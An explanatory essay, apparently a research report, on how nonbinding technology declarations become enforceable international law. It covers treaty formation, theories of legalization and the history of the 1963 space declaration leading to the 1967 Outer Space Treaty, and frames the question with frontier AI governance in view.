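# When Nonbinding Technology Declarations Became Enforceable International Rules, and What This Implies for Frontier AI

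## Declarations, treaties and how to tell that a rule has hardened

A nonbinding declaration is a text that states or companies adopt without taking on a legal duty. Lawyers call such texts soft law. Governments often adopt one when a technology is new. The UN General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles for outer space in 1963, and since 2023 governments and companies have adopted a series of declarations on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some declarations later harden, which means their content becomes a legal duty on named actors, as the space principles did in a treaty of 1967. Many others remain nonbinding. Whether the frontier AI texts are likely to harden depends on what the hardened texts had that the others lacked. Comparing them requires consistent terms and a consistent test for whether a text has hardened.

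### What separates a declaration from a treaty

*Some Reflections on the Relationship of Treaties and Soft Law* (Boyle, 1999) uses "soft law" to cover declarations of intergovernmental conferences, General Assembly resolutions, and the codes, guidelines and recommendations of international organisations. States negotiate these texts carefully and often want them to influence conduct. But the texts are not treaties, because states do not intend them to create legal rights and duties.

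The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main code on how states make treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A document's title therefore doesn't determine whether it is a treaty. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, but the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development is not. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, which gives both examples, says that readers must establish what the parties intended in each case and that this can be difficult.

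*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes the usual signs that a text is meant to bind. It uses the language of obligation, provides for signature and ratification, and goes to the UN for registration. Drafters who want no legal duty can say so. The states that signed the 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security specified that it could not be registered as a treaty, and the forest principles of 1992 have the words "Non-Legally Binding" in their title. If the parties give no sign either way, lawyers assume that a significant agreement between states is binding.

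Surface wording is a poor guide for language models too. In *IntLawNER*, Skura, Bouffanais and Wernli (2026) had models label the legal instruments named in UN resolutions and court judgments. The models' average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false labels, was 0.737 for treaties and 0.395 for soft law, the lowest of seven categories.

The newest official definition of a nonbinding international agreement is still provisional. It comes from the International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that codifies international law. Fife, who chaired the drafting committee, presented it in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (2026). It covers a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such" creates no rights or obligations, and has no other binding effects, under international law. Because the definition refers only to international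 law, the same text could still bind a participant under its own national law. The committee excluded private entities from the project, so the definition doesn't cover a company's voluntary safety pledge, although such a pledge is a nonbinding declaration in the wider sense.

### From adopted text to law in force

A signed treaty is usually not yet law. Negotiators first adopt the text, which fixes its wording. At a conference, this takes two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless they choose another rule. Representatives then sign. Signature alone binds a state to some treaties, mostly routine agreements between two countries. If the treaty also requires ratification, signing shows only that the state is willing to proceed toward it. Even then, the Vienna Convention requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear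 that it will not join.

Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound. The gap between signing and ratifying gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. Entry into force is the date on which the treaty starts to bind its parties, usually after a set number of states have ratified it. Some treaties also require ratification by particular kinds of state.

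A treaty can take years to enter into force. States adopted the Vienna Convention in May 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980. A companion treaty of 1986, on agreements with international organisations, was still not in force when the United Nations Treaty Collection issued its guide in 1999. Even a treaty in force creates no duties for a state that has not consented to them, which matters a great deal when only a handful of countries have a technology.

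Negotiators sometimes begin with a framework convention, which sets general duties and institutions, and leave detailed rules to later treaties called protocols. For example, the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer was followed by the 1987 Montreal Protocol. The Council of Europe chose the framework form for its 2024 convention on AI.

### Binding and enforceable

Every treaty in force binds its parties, and they may not use their domestic law to excuse a breach. A binding rule is also enforceable if some body or procedure can impose a consequence for breaking it. Much international law is binding but not enforceable. The 1963 treaty that bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is precise and legally binding, but it gives almost no authority to any third party.

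Courts only partly fill the gap. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented, whether by special agreement, through a clause in a treaty (over 300 treaties contain one) or by a standing declaration. States can withdraw such consent. The United States accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction in 1946 and withdrew in 1985, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025). A judgment binds the parties, but if the loser ignores it, the other side's recourse is to ask the UN Security Council for enforcement, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

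Only states can appear before the court as parties, so companies cannot bring cases there. A national or regional authority will normally have to impose any legal duty on an AI developer.

A state injured by the breach of a binding rule may also retaliate within limits, for instance by withdrawing trade concessions under the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), and international lenders can withhold money. Breach of a nonbinding text gives other governments no ground for a legal claim, but they can complain and apply political pressure.

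### Obligation, precision and delegation

"Binding" and "nonbinding" are too coarse to describe most real texts. Abbott and colleagues divide legalization, or how law-like an arrangement is, into three dimensions that can vary independently. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the actors under it. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines what they must do. Delegation is how much authority they have given third parties to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. The ratings below come from Abbott and colleagues, who offer them as a rough guide, not a strict ranking.

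| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Original European competition rules | High | Low | High |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on ozone (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, a UN environment and development programme (1992) | Low | High | Moderate |
| Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Low | High | Low |

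The European competition rules were mostly quite vague, but a detailed body of law developed because courts and a commission had the power to apply them. Most international rules have no such interpreter. The states subject to a rule decide for themselves what it means, so vague wording lets them excuse almost anything.

Ratings also change over time. The ozone regime began with a binding but loosely worded convention and gained precise rules in a protocol two years later. Its parties then adopted a noncompliance procedure, first in a resolution and later, as Boyle recounts, in an annex to the protocol. The regime's precision increased first, then its delegation increased modestly, while obligation was high throughout.

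A treaty can also be legally binding but require very little. The 1992 climate convention requires its parties to act on greenhouse gases, but Boyle finds its core articles so cautiously worded that they may not create any real obligations. Schott, in *Soft Law's Journey*, sees the same dilution in the Paris Agreement of 2015 and the Pandemic Agreement of 2025, which mix firm duties with softer clauses. Several provisions of the Pandemic Agreement only "encourage" or "urge" governments to act. The existence of a treaty is therefore weak evidence that a rule has hardened, and the wording of its clauses has to be checked as well.

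None of the three dimensions measures compliance. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave it out of their definition so that researchers can ask separately whether more law produces more compliance. A rule can therefore harden even if it is widely ignored, or be generally respected without being binding.

### Four routes to a legal duty

States can make a declaration's content binding by adopting it in a treaty. The UN Environment Programme issued guidelines on environmental impact assessment in 1987, and negotiators incorporated them into a European regional convention in 1991. The process took longer for the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was explicitly aspirational. The later International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights spelled out in binding form what the declaration had only sketched.

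A declaration can become binding domestically, through national or EU law. A legislature may enact its content, or a regulator may make it a condition of a licence. Some countries have put the Universal Declaration into their constitutions. This route is attractive for technologies in private hands because a national regulator can fine a firm or revoke its licence, while an international court cannot.

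In the reference route, a voluntary text can become binding without being changed, because a treaty or contract refers to it. The International Maritime Organization's constitution gives it no power to take binding decisions. However, the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea requires or permits states, depending on the provision, to apply "generally accepted rules and standards" from the competent international organisation, and Boyle concludes that this may make some of the organisation's recommendations obligatory. Similarly, the World Bank's policies on environmental assessment become legally binding once a loan agreement incorporates them.

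Customary law is the hardest of the four to identify. It is unwritten, and it can bind states that never signed anything. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) require both a general practice among states and acceptance of that practice as law, meaning that states follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not have lasted for any particular length of time.

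How much a declaration contributes to custom is disputed. The Institut de Droit International (1987), a learned society of international lawyers, held that if a resolution stating existing law passes without a negative vote or abstention, the statement is presumed correct unless rebutted. The Commission is more guarded in its commentaries on the draft conclusions (2018). A resolution can be evidence of custom or give impetus to it, but there is no "instant custom", and a provision does not prove a customary rule if state practice is absent or inconsistent. A declaration that expresses hopes for a new technology, without purporting to state existing law, would not raise the Institut's presumption.

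Two further rules limit how far customary international law can govern AI. A state that objects clearly and persistently while a custom is forming is exempt from it for as long as it maintains the objection. The conduct of companies, however uniform, does not count as the practice that forms custom, though it may be relevant in assessing what states do.

### A test for hardening

Four questions decide whether a rule in a declaration has hardened:

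1. Is there a legal duty in force? A treaty still waiting for ratifications does not qualify, nor does a clause that only encourages.
2. Can its content be traced to the earlier text, through shared wording, definitions or figures, or an express citation?
3. Can a body impose a consequence for breach?
4. Does the duty cover the states or firms that hold the technology?

A rule has hardened fully if all four answers are yes. It has hardened partially if a traceable duty is in force but no body can impose a consequence, or important holders of the technology fall outside the duty. It has not hardened if no traceable duty is in force. Each rule is judged separately, so a single declaration may contain one rule that hardened fully and another that never hardened.

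Suppose forty states declare that operators of cloud-seeding drones should give neighbouring countries 24 hours' warning before flying near a border. Every operator is based in one of two countries, Arden and Belmar. Five years later, a treaty makes the warning a duty and cites the declaration in its preamble. Thirty states, including Arden, ratify the treaty, and it enters into force. Belmar signs but does not ratify. The treaty provides for an annual meeting, which has no power over violators.

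The duty is in force and its origin is clear, but the outcome is "partial" because nobody can penalise a breach and the duty doesn't cover Belmar's operators. If Arden made the warning a licence condition that its aviation regulator could enforce by grounding the fleet, the rule would become enforceable against Arden's firms. The outcome would remain "partial" until Belmar did something equivalent. If the treaty had stalled at signing and no national law had taken its place, the outcome would have been "none".

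### Why a later treaty does not prove influence

It is easier to trace a treaty's content to a declaration than to prove that the declaration caused the treaty. A treaty may follow a declaration on the same subject and have no other connection to it. Even where the treaty borrows the declaration's wording, states might have concluded the treaty without the declaration.

The International Atomic Energy Agency published nonbinding guidelines in 1985. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and later that year states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. According to Boyle, the guidelines formed the basis for the convention's rapid adoption. But the explosion was a focusing event, meaning an accident or scandal that brings sudden public pressure for rules, and it might well have produced a treaty without the guidelines. The safest reading is that the guidelines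 supplied text and saved time. We don't know whether they would have become a treaty without the explosion.

Governments that already want a treaty may issue a declaration as a first step, in which case the same political will explains both documents. Starting from existing treaties also creates selection bias, because researchers will usually find some earlier resolution or code on the topic but miss the declarations that never led to a treaty.

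When a binding rule copies a declaration's wording, that is good evidence that the rule's content came from the declaration. Showing that the declaration caused states to adopt the rule requires more evidence, such as a negotiating mandate that names the declaration as its starting point, or records of delegates relying on the declaration to settle a dispute. A negotiating mandate is a formal decision by an international body to start drafting a binding text, often with a deadline. Showing cause also requires comparison with similar technologies for which states issued a declaration but no binding rule followed.

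## Theories of why states start with nonbinding texts and when they move on

Companies rarely negotiate an important contract for months and then declare that no court can enforce it, but states often make their agreements nonbinding, even on matters of great importance to them. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, find this puzzling because international law offers few ways to make a promise credible, and the formal treaty is the most obvious of them. Any explanation of why states choose nonbinding agreements also implies what would have to change before they accept binding ones. The main theories differ on what that change is, so past cases can help to choose between them.

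### Cost and uncertainty

In 2000 Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who helped devise the three-part measure of legalization, explained the choice between binding and nonbinding texts as a trade-off. Binding law makes a promise more credible because breaking it has more serious consequences, and it can set up courts or committees to interpret the rule. States want these advantages most when they have much to gain from cooperation and much to fear from cheating. But governments bargain fiercely over legal duties, give up freedom of action in sensitive areas and may find the resulting rules hard to adapt. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) summarises the conditions under which Abbott and Snidal expect states to accept less binding commitments: many parties, uncertain facts, a politically charged subject, unequal gains and difficult ratification at home.

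A new technology often meets several of these conditions at once. A nonbinding text lets governments try out a rule and revise it as they learn. In later work, Abbott and Snidal described three pathways to stronger cooperation. States can add detail to a framework convention, add members to a treaty that began with a small group, or turn a nonbinding text into a binding one. They can also combine the three. Abbott and Snidal also wrote that a nonbinding text is often "preferable on its own terms", and they did not think that every such text is on its way to becoming law.

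John Kirton and Michael Trebilcock, whom Shaffer and Pollack also review, regard soft law as a second-best substitute that states create when treaty negotiations fail. Better knowledge may be enough to move states from a declaration to binding rules if they chose the declaration as a first step. If they settled for it after treaty negotiations failed, the states that blocked the treaty are probably still opposed, and better knowledge may not change their minds.

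Parts of the cost argument are weaker than they look. A flexible text loosens everyone's promises, so a state that gains freedom also has less assurance about what other states will do. Guzman and Meyer add that ratification is usually not difficult. Authoritarian governments rarely face a legislature that can stop them, and in British-style parliamentary systems the executive normally controls the vote. Even a US president can choose among a treaty that needs two-thirds of the Senate, an agreement that needs a simple majority in both houses, and one that needs no vote in Congress.

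Less uncertainty can also make agreement harder. Countries may accept a general rule while nobody knows which of them will profit from a technology. Once that becomes clear, the likely losers have a reason to resist. Abbott and Snidal's theory therefore needs a second condition, that the new information doesn't reveal a serious conflict of interest.

Nonbinding texts do not always come first. A Carnegie Endowment (2000) summary of a set of case studies reported that soft law mostly filled gaps in binding law or added norms to it, and that few nonbinding texts stood alone. The researchers may have picked cases in areas that already had treaties, but the finding still suggests that a declaration is more likely to become binding when a related treaty exists, because the treaty can give it legal weight by referring to it.

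### The price of a breach

Guzman and Meyer start from the consequences of breaking a promise. If a company breaks a contract, a court can order it to pay damages, which the other side receives, so the two together lose nothing. States rarely pay damages. A state that breaks a treaty damages its reputation for keeping its word, and no other state gains what it has lost. If Russia broke an arms control agreement with the United States, governments everywhere would trust Russia less, but the United States would not be any richer. Retaliation, such as raising tariffs, also hurts both sides.

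A treaty is the most solemn promise a state can make, so breaking one harms the violator more than breaking a nonbinding text. The greater harm deters some breaches but increases the parties' joint loss from those that still happen.

Guzman and Meyer divide the possible outcomes into three groups. In some cases states would keep a promise whether or not it was binding, so the form makes no difference. In others they would keep a treaty but break a nonbinding text, so the treaty is better. In the remaining cases a state would break either one, and the treaty only makes the breach more damaging. States should choose the binding form if they expect to gain more from the extra compliance than they lose from the added damage of breaches.

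The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that compliance brings the parties a joint gain of 100 and that a breach brings no gain. The chance of compliance is 70% with a nonbinding text and 80% with a treaty. For simplicity, assume that a breach of the nonbinding text causes the parties no loss.

| | Nonbinding text | Treaty, joint loss of 30 per breach | Treaty, joint loss of 60 per breach |
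|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of compliance | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Expected gain | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Expected loss from breach | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Net value | 70 | 74 | 68 |

Binding form adds 10 to the expected gain. If a breach causes a joint loss of 30, the remaining 20% chance of breach creates an expected loss of 6, so the treaty is better. If the joint loss is 60, the expected loss is 12 and the nonbinding text is better. The two are equal when the joint loss is 50. In general, binding form is better if the increase in the chance of compliance, multiplied by the joint gain, is greater than the remaining chance of breach, multiplied by the joint loss.

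The same calculation suggests when states would move to a treaty. Suppose a new technique makes the rule easier to keep, and the chances of compliance rise to 80% with a nonbinding text and 90% with a treaty. Binding form still adds 10, but with a loss of 60 if the treaty is breached, the expected loss falls from 12 to 6, so the treaty is now the better choice. On this reasoning, states are more likely to make a rule binding once most of them can easily keep it.

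The result depends heavily on the assumption that breaching a nonbinding text causes no loss, but such a breach can still bring political pressure. If each breach caused the parties a loss of 10, the nonbinding text's net value would fall to 67, one point below that of the treaty with a loss of 60. In practice, the penalty also affects the chance of compliance, since doubling it should deter more breaches.

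Scott and Stephan raise a different doubt in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, citing some evidence from individual contracts that coercive penalties can crowd out voluntary cooperation. If a treaty left compliance at 70% in the example, it would add nothing to the expected gain. With a 30% chance of breach and a loss of 30 per breach, it would leave the parties worse off by 9 on average.

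In this calculation, Guzman and Meyer also assume that states maximise their joint gain and compensate any state that loses. In their example, the United States might obtain tougher environmental standards from Mexico by offering better treatment of illegal immigrants. Without such compensation, a state that expects to lose has no reason to maximise the joint gain.

Nobody can observe these probabilities and losses, which is perhaps the theory's biggest difficulty. An analyst who knows how a case ended can always choose numbers that fit. Testing the theory requires separate evidence of how easily states could comply, such as whether they already had the necessary equipment or laws.

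### Rules that may never need to harden

Some rules work without legal force. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, a nonbinding agreement that had 27 members when Guzman and Meyer wrote, harmonises how its members inspect ships for compliance with pollution and safety conventions. Once the members have settled on a procedure, none has much reason to depart from it. A treaty would add little, so the lack of one does not mean the memorandum failed.

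A nonbinding text may also suit a state that expects to change the rules later. In this argument, which builds on Meyer's *Soft Law as Delegation* (2009), states delegate the power to revise the rules. Formal renegotiation is slow, and in many agreements any party can block it. When breaking the old rule has only minor consequences, one leading state can announce a new one and wait for the rest to follow. Guzman and Meyer expect states to accept this arrangement when they doubt both that today's rule will suit future circumstances and that they could renegotiate it, and when one state or a small group can plausibly lead.

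Their example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of states (45 at the time) that agrees on nonbinding controls on nuclear exports. Governments formed it in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, and its guidelines ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India. In 2005 and 2006 the United States negotiated a nuclear deal with India before seeking the group's approval, and in December 2006 Congress changed US law to allow such a deal. Other members heavily criticised the United States, but in September 2008 the group agreed to exempt India from the restriction.

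Guzman and Meyer accept that this flexibility can hurt the followers, because a leader who credibly refuses to return to the old rule can push them into a change that leaves them worse off. States that foresee this have a reason to insist on a binding text, which the leader has a reason to refuse. The theory doesn't predict which side will prevail.

### Trading legal form for depth and monitoring

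Legal form is one of several things states negotiate over. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala argued in 2005 that form trades off against monitoring and against depth, meaning how much a state must change its behaviour. A government that won't accept a demanding legal duty may accept a less demanding one, or make the same commitment as a political promise. Guzman and Meyer similarly argue that a state that agrees to leave a text nonbinding should be able to extract concessions on its content.

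A declaration may therefore lose some of its content when it becomes binding. The softer clauses that Schott found in the Paris and Pandemic Agreements are consistent with this. Compliance figures can then mislead, because a state can easily comply with a rule that requires nothing new. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* distinguishes compliance (conformity with a rule) from effectiveness (whether the rule changed what the state did). Some international relations scholars suspect that much of international law has high compliance but low effectiveness.

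The trade-off applies when governments' willingness to cooperate stays the same. If a disaster or a cheap substitute makes them more willing, a rule can become binding, deeper and better monitored at once. A deep and binding treaty concluded ten years after a weak declaration therefore does not refute Raustiala. A fairer test would compare drafts from the same negotiation, where delegates may have traded one feature for another.

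Raustiala also argues that states choose treaties as often as they do because domestic campaigners demand them. Campaigners believe that binding agreements work better, and such agreements give them more chances to influence policy. Guzman and Meyer are sceptical, because experienced campaigners would learn that a nonbinding text sometimes achieves more, and because US law lets the executive wait up to 60 days after concluding a binding agreement before telling Congress.

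Guzman also argued that legal form mainly lets states show they are serious, and that the overall level of commitment matters more than form. Raustiala (2008), in *Raustiala on How International Law Works*, agreed only "to some degree". If Guzman is right, a declaration with strong monitoring and heavy political backing could constrain states about as well as a weak treaty.

The theories make conflicting predictions about monitoring. According to an account of Raustiala's article on the legal blog LoyarBurok (2012), Abbott and Snidal expect states to prefer treaties when breaches are hard to detect. The loss-avoidance argument implies the opposite. A breach harms a state's reputation only if others learn of it, so making a text binding does little to deter hidden cheating. The two views are compatible if the treaty itself creates inspections, but they conflict if inspections are not feasible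 or no state will allow them.

### Disagreement between powerful states

The theories so far assume that states want roughly the same outcome and worry mainly about cheating. Many scholars model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do best by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. The usual remedy is monitoring and penalties, which binding law can supply. Shaffer and Pollack think scholars overuse this model. They cite a search by the legal scholar Richard McAdams that found more than 3,000 law articles mentioning the prisoner's dilemma but only 75 mentioning the "battle of the sexes", a game in which both players want to agree but each prefers different terms.

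When states disagree over terms, a state that dislikes an existing treaty can use a nonbinding text to weaken it. The state promotes a declaration in another organisation where it has more allies, then cites the declaration when others interpret the treaty. Small states use this tactic too, though with fewer resources. Shaffer and Pollack expect states to prefer a binding counter-rule if they are sure of their interests and have enough support, and to settle for a nonbinding one otherwise.

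Competition between nonbinding standards and treaties can weaken both. Delegates bargain harder over a nonbinding standard once they expect it to count in a trade dispute, and the standard loses the informality that made it useful. The treaty's meaning becomes less certain because judges and governments have competing principles to consider.

Shaffer and Pollack therefore apply the idea of steady progress from declaration to law only to cases where powerful states agree. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, whom they cite, goes further and considers agreement among the economic powers, above all the United States and the European Union, necessary for any regulatory regime to succeed. The relevant powers may be different for a particular technology, since a state can have a large market without having the technology.

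An analyst who infers from a treaty's failure that powerful states disagreed cannot then use that disagreement to explain the failure without circular reasoning. Votes, drafts and statements from before the outcome are better evidence of disagreement. They can also help reveal delegates' motives, though a delegate who wants to prepare a treaty and one who wants to prevent it may both vote for the same declaration. Their responses to a proposed negotiating mandate show their motives more clearly.

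### Pressure from earlier adopters

States may also change their view of what is acceptable. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes three stages in the development of a norm, a shared standard of proper behaviour. First, campaigners promote the norm, often through existing bodies such as the UN, and some governments adopt it for domestic reasons. If enough states adopt it, the norm reaches a tipping point. In the second stage, called a cascade, other governments follow under international pressure, even if nobody at home is asking them to. In the third, states internalise the norm.

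A declaration helps campaigners in the first stage because it shows who has joined and who hasn't. Shaffer and Pollack review work by David Trubek and other scholars of persuasion and learning, who similarly argue that nonbinding standards can become binding as uncertainty falls and consensus grows.

But a norm can spread without becoming law. States that have fully internalised a standard may see no need for a treaty, so internalisation, the last stage, could make hardening less likely. The number of adopters can also be misleading. A country gives up nothing by renouncing a technology it doesn't have, and a hundred such promises put little pressure on the two or three countries that do have it.

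Evidence for a norm has to be separate from the behaviour the norm is meant to explain. In *Finnemore and Sikkink*, a critic on adambrown.info accuses the two scholars of tautology for treating the existence of slavery as proof of the norm that made slavery possible. Similarly, an analyst who uses the treaty to date the tipping point has not shown that the tipping point produced the treaty. To test the theory, the analyst must decide beforehand how many states, and which ones, have to adopt the norm to reach the tipping point.

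### Predictions for the case histories

Each prediction below comes with evidence that would count against it.

1. States make a rule binding after they have settled the main facts and costs, as Abbott and Snidal's theory implies. A treaty concluded while governments still disputed the basic science would count against this, as would a text that stayed nonbinding long after the dispute ended.
2. Most parties can already keep the rule, or can see a cheap way to do so, before they accept it as law. If states regularly adopt binding rules that few of them can meet, the loss-avoidance theory of Guzman and Meyer is in trouble.
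3. Rules that nobody gains by breaking stay nonbinding, and states follow them anyway. Widespread breach of such a text would show that the rule involved more than coordination.
4. Where one state leads in a technology and expects to want different rules later, the text stays nonbinding and that state revises it in practice. An early treaty that the leader itself promoted would be a counterexample.
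5. When negotiators make a text binding, they weaken its demands or its monitoring, as Raustiala's trade-off implies. Records of a single negotiation in which legal force, depth and monitoring all increased, with no change in outside circumstances, would count against this.
6. A declaration hardens fully only if the main holders of the technology agree on its terms. If they disagree, rival texts appear in different organisations, as Shaffer and Pollack expect. A rule that became enforceable against a major holder over its sustained objection would be strong evidence against the prediction.
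7. If Finnemore and Sikkink are right that norms spread through a cascade, and the cascade leads to law, then adoption speeds up before the treaty and the late adopters have little domestic pressure to join. A treaty that a few states drafted before the declaration had spread would need another explanation.
8. When breaches are hard to detect and no inspection is possible, states either choose a treaty, as Abbott and Snidal's argument implies, or stay with a nonbinding text, as loss avoidance implies. A consistent pattern across such cases would favour one theory over the other.

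## Space: principles that became a treaty and guidelines that became licence conditions

Between 1963 and 2007, UN members agreed on several nonbinding texts about activities in space. The first became the core of a treaty in less than four years. Three later sets of principles, on television broadcasting, remote sensing and nuclear power, never became treaties. National regulators made guidelines on orbital debris binding by adding them to the conditions of the licences that satellite operators need.

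### What the treaty took from the 1963 declaration

The UN General Assembly adopted the nine principles of its *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1963) without a vote on 13 December. Under the declaration's opening words, states "should be guided by" the principles, but the principles themselves often use "shall", as a treaty would. Lee and Freeland (2003), in *The Crystallisation of General Assembly Space Declarations into Customary International Law*, found a counterpart for each of the nine in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The full texts, published side by side in one volume (United Nations, 2002), show how little the wording changed.

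| Subject | 1963 declaration | 1967 treaty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial claims | Paragraph 3: no national appropriation by sovereignty, use, occupation or other means | Article II | Same ban, now naming the Moon |
| Private operators | Paragraph 5: states are responsible for them and must authorise and supervise them | Article VI | Almost none |
| Damage | Paragraph 8: launching states are liable | Article VII | Almost none |
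| Interference | Paragraph 6: due regard for other states, and consultation before potentially harmful experiments | Article IX | Adds a duty to avoid harmful contamination |
| Astronauts | Paragraph 9: assistance and prompt return | Article V | Adds a duty to report dangers to astronauts |
| Weapons | No equivalent | Article IV | Bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and military bases and weapons tests on celestial bodies |

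The article on weapons was the main addition, but Cheng (1997) points out in *The 1967 Space Treaty* that its ban on nuclear weapons in orbit came from a separate nonbinding resolution of October 1963. The new part was the rule that states may use the Moon and other celestial bodies only for peaceful purposes.

The negotiating record is better evidence of the declaration's influence on the treaty than their shared wording. In December 1965 the General Assembly asked the legal subcommittee of its space committee to consider putting the legal principles into "international agreement form". The mandate was weak, with no deadline and applying only "in the future as appropriate", but it came six months before the two draft treaties. The treaty's preamble also cites the declaration.

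Delegates relied on the declaration when they argued over wording. Dembling and Arons (1967), in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty*, written while both were NASA lawyers, describe a dispute over a Soviet phrase banning "discrimination of any kind". The US delegate replied that the declaration's words "on a basis of equality" already covered the point, but the treaty includes both phrases. Nobody disputed that the treaty should cover the "use" of space as well as its exploration, because the declaration already did. The first three articles passed with little debate, which Dembling and Arons attribute to the existing agreement on the declaration's first four paragraphs.

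### The American and Soviet bargain

President Lyndon Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May 1966. Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko made a similar proposal on 30 May, and both governments submitted drafts on 16 June. Arthur Goldberg, the US ambassador to the UN, later recalled that the two sides had agreed on 80 percent of the content before formal talks began in July, according to *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy.

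The US draft covered only celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space. The United States accepted the wider scope. In return, the Soviet delegation agreed to consider American provisions on reporting scientific results and on free access to all areas of celestial bodies.

Two disagreements were harder to settle. The United States wanted "full access at all times" to other countries' installations on the Moon to check for weapons. The Soviet Union would accept visits only "on a basis of reciprocity", and American negotiators feared the Soviet Union might refuse inspections by promising not to make any itself. The Soviet Union also wanted any country that hosted a satellite-tracking station for one party to offer the same facilities to all. The United States said it could not commit other countries' territory, and Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which had tracking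 agreements with Washington, also objected.

In the autumn the Soviet Union dropped its demand for equal access to tracking stations. The United States accepted reciprocal visits to lunar installations with reasonable advance notice. The treaty does not provide for inspection of spacecraft in orbit, where the ban on nuclear weapons matters most.

This exchange fits Raustiala's idea that states trade monitoring for legal form. But over the whole period from 1963 to 1967, the rules gained legal force, new content and a limited right of inspection together. The trade-off could still hold, because the approaching Moon landings had made both governments keener on a deal.

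Countries other than the United States and the Soviet Union had less influence than a 28-member committee working by consensus would suggest. *The exclusive making of space law* (van Eijk, 2025) uses records from 18 archives to show that the two powers wrote both the 1963 declaration and the 1967 treaty largely in secret. In 1963 they agreed to oppose other countries' amendments, and they kept environmental language that India wanted out of the declaration. India's delegate, Krishna Rao, called for a binding treaty as soon as the committee had approved the declaration. In 1966 he brought a complete draft of his own, but the Lebanese delegate persuaded him not to submit it. The *New York Times* published the final treaty four days before the UN Secretariat received a copy.

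*The Province of All Mankind* gives developing countries more credit. Brazil, for example, pressed to move the promise that exploration would benefit all countries from the preamble into Article I, where it would bind the parties. Developing countries won this change, but it had little practical effect because the US Senate's foreign relations committee then recorded its understanding that the clause did not limit America's right to decide how to share the benefits of its space programme.

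### Why both powers wanted a treaty by 1966

The United States already accepted the principles, so the Soviet Union only had to persuade it to put them in a treaty. Cheng writes that American insistence alone kept the ban on territorial claims from becoming a treaty in 1961. The United States changed its position when it began to fear that Soviet cosmonauts would reach the Moon first. In December 1965 Goldberg told the General Assembly that the need for a treaty would be real within a few years. Within six weeks, the Soviet probe Luna 9 made the first soft landing on the Moon and sent back photographs.

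Neither government knew which of them would land first, so each could value a rule that stopped the winner from claiming territory. This counts against the prediction that states make a rule binding only after they have settled the main facts, because both governments accepted the ban while the most important fact was still unknown.

The treaty also required neither superpower to give up much. Missiles on land and in submarines were more practical than bombs in orbit, and critics complained that the treaty banned things neither side planned to do. Deputy defence secretary Cyrus Vance assured senators that the Soviet Union could hide only a small number of nuclear weapons in orbit, too few to pose a significant threat. The lack of orbital inspection therefore mattered less than it would have for a weapon that could change the military balance. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to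 0 in April 1967, and it entered into force on 10 October.

Johnson had other motives. His secretary of state, Dean Rusk, wanted to show that the superpowers could cooperate despite the Vietnam War. An article in The Space Review cites a secret 1966 State Department document as proof that Johnson wanted the treaty so he could cut space spending and pay for the war. Savings may have mattered to him, but they do not explain why the Soviets agreed. The race to the Moon explains both governments' interest and the timing.

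The first dispute over the weapons ban showed how much freedom the parties had kept to interpret it. Two days before the signing ceremony, the Soviet Union successfully tested a missile that could travel through part of an orbit before dropping its warhead. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said the missile did not violate the treaty because it did not complete an orbit. Some officials at NASA and the State Department disagreed, but no court or committee had authority to decide the question.

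### Whether the declaration was already law

Many lawyers believe the declaration's principles bound states as customary law before the treaty existed. Dembling and Arons treated the declaration as evidence of custom. Lee and Freeland think it probably codified principles that governments had accepted during the negotiations, given the positive statements of almost all delegations. Cheng suggested in 1965 that a unanimous resolution could be evidence of "instant" custom, an idea the International Law Commission later rejected.

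The claim is strongest for freedom of passage, because satellites had crossed other countries' territory since 1957 without asking permission, and governments had not protested. Manfred Lachs, a judge at the International Court of Justice, cited this practice to show that custom can form quickly. The claim is much weaker for liability or the supervision of private operators. In 1963 only two countries had launched satellites on their own rockets, so there was hardly any practice on these subjects, let alone the widespread and representative practice that the Commission now requires.

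India's demand for a treaty and the sudden American interest in one suggest that governments expected a treaty to add something to the declaration. Senator Albert Gore warned that states become bound through treaties or years of practice, and that a resolution passed by a divided vote would not have the force of law for those who voted no. His warning does not settle whether the 1963 declaration was binding, because the vote on it was not divided.

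### Three sets of principles that never became treaties

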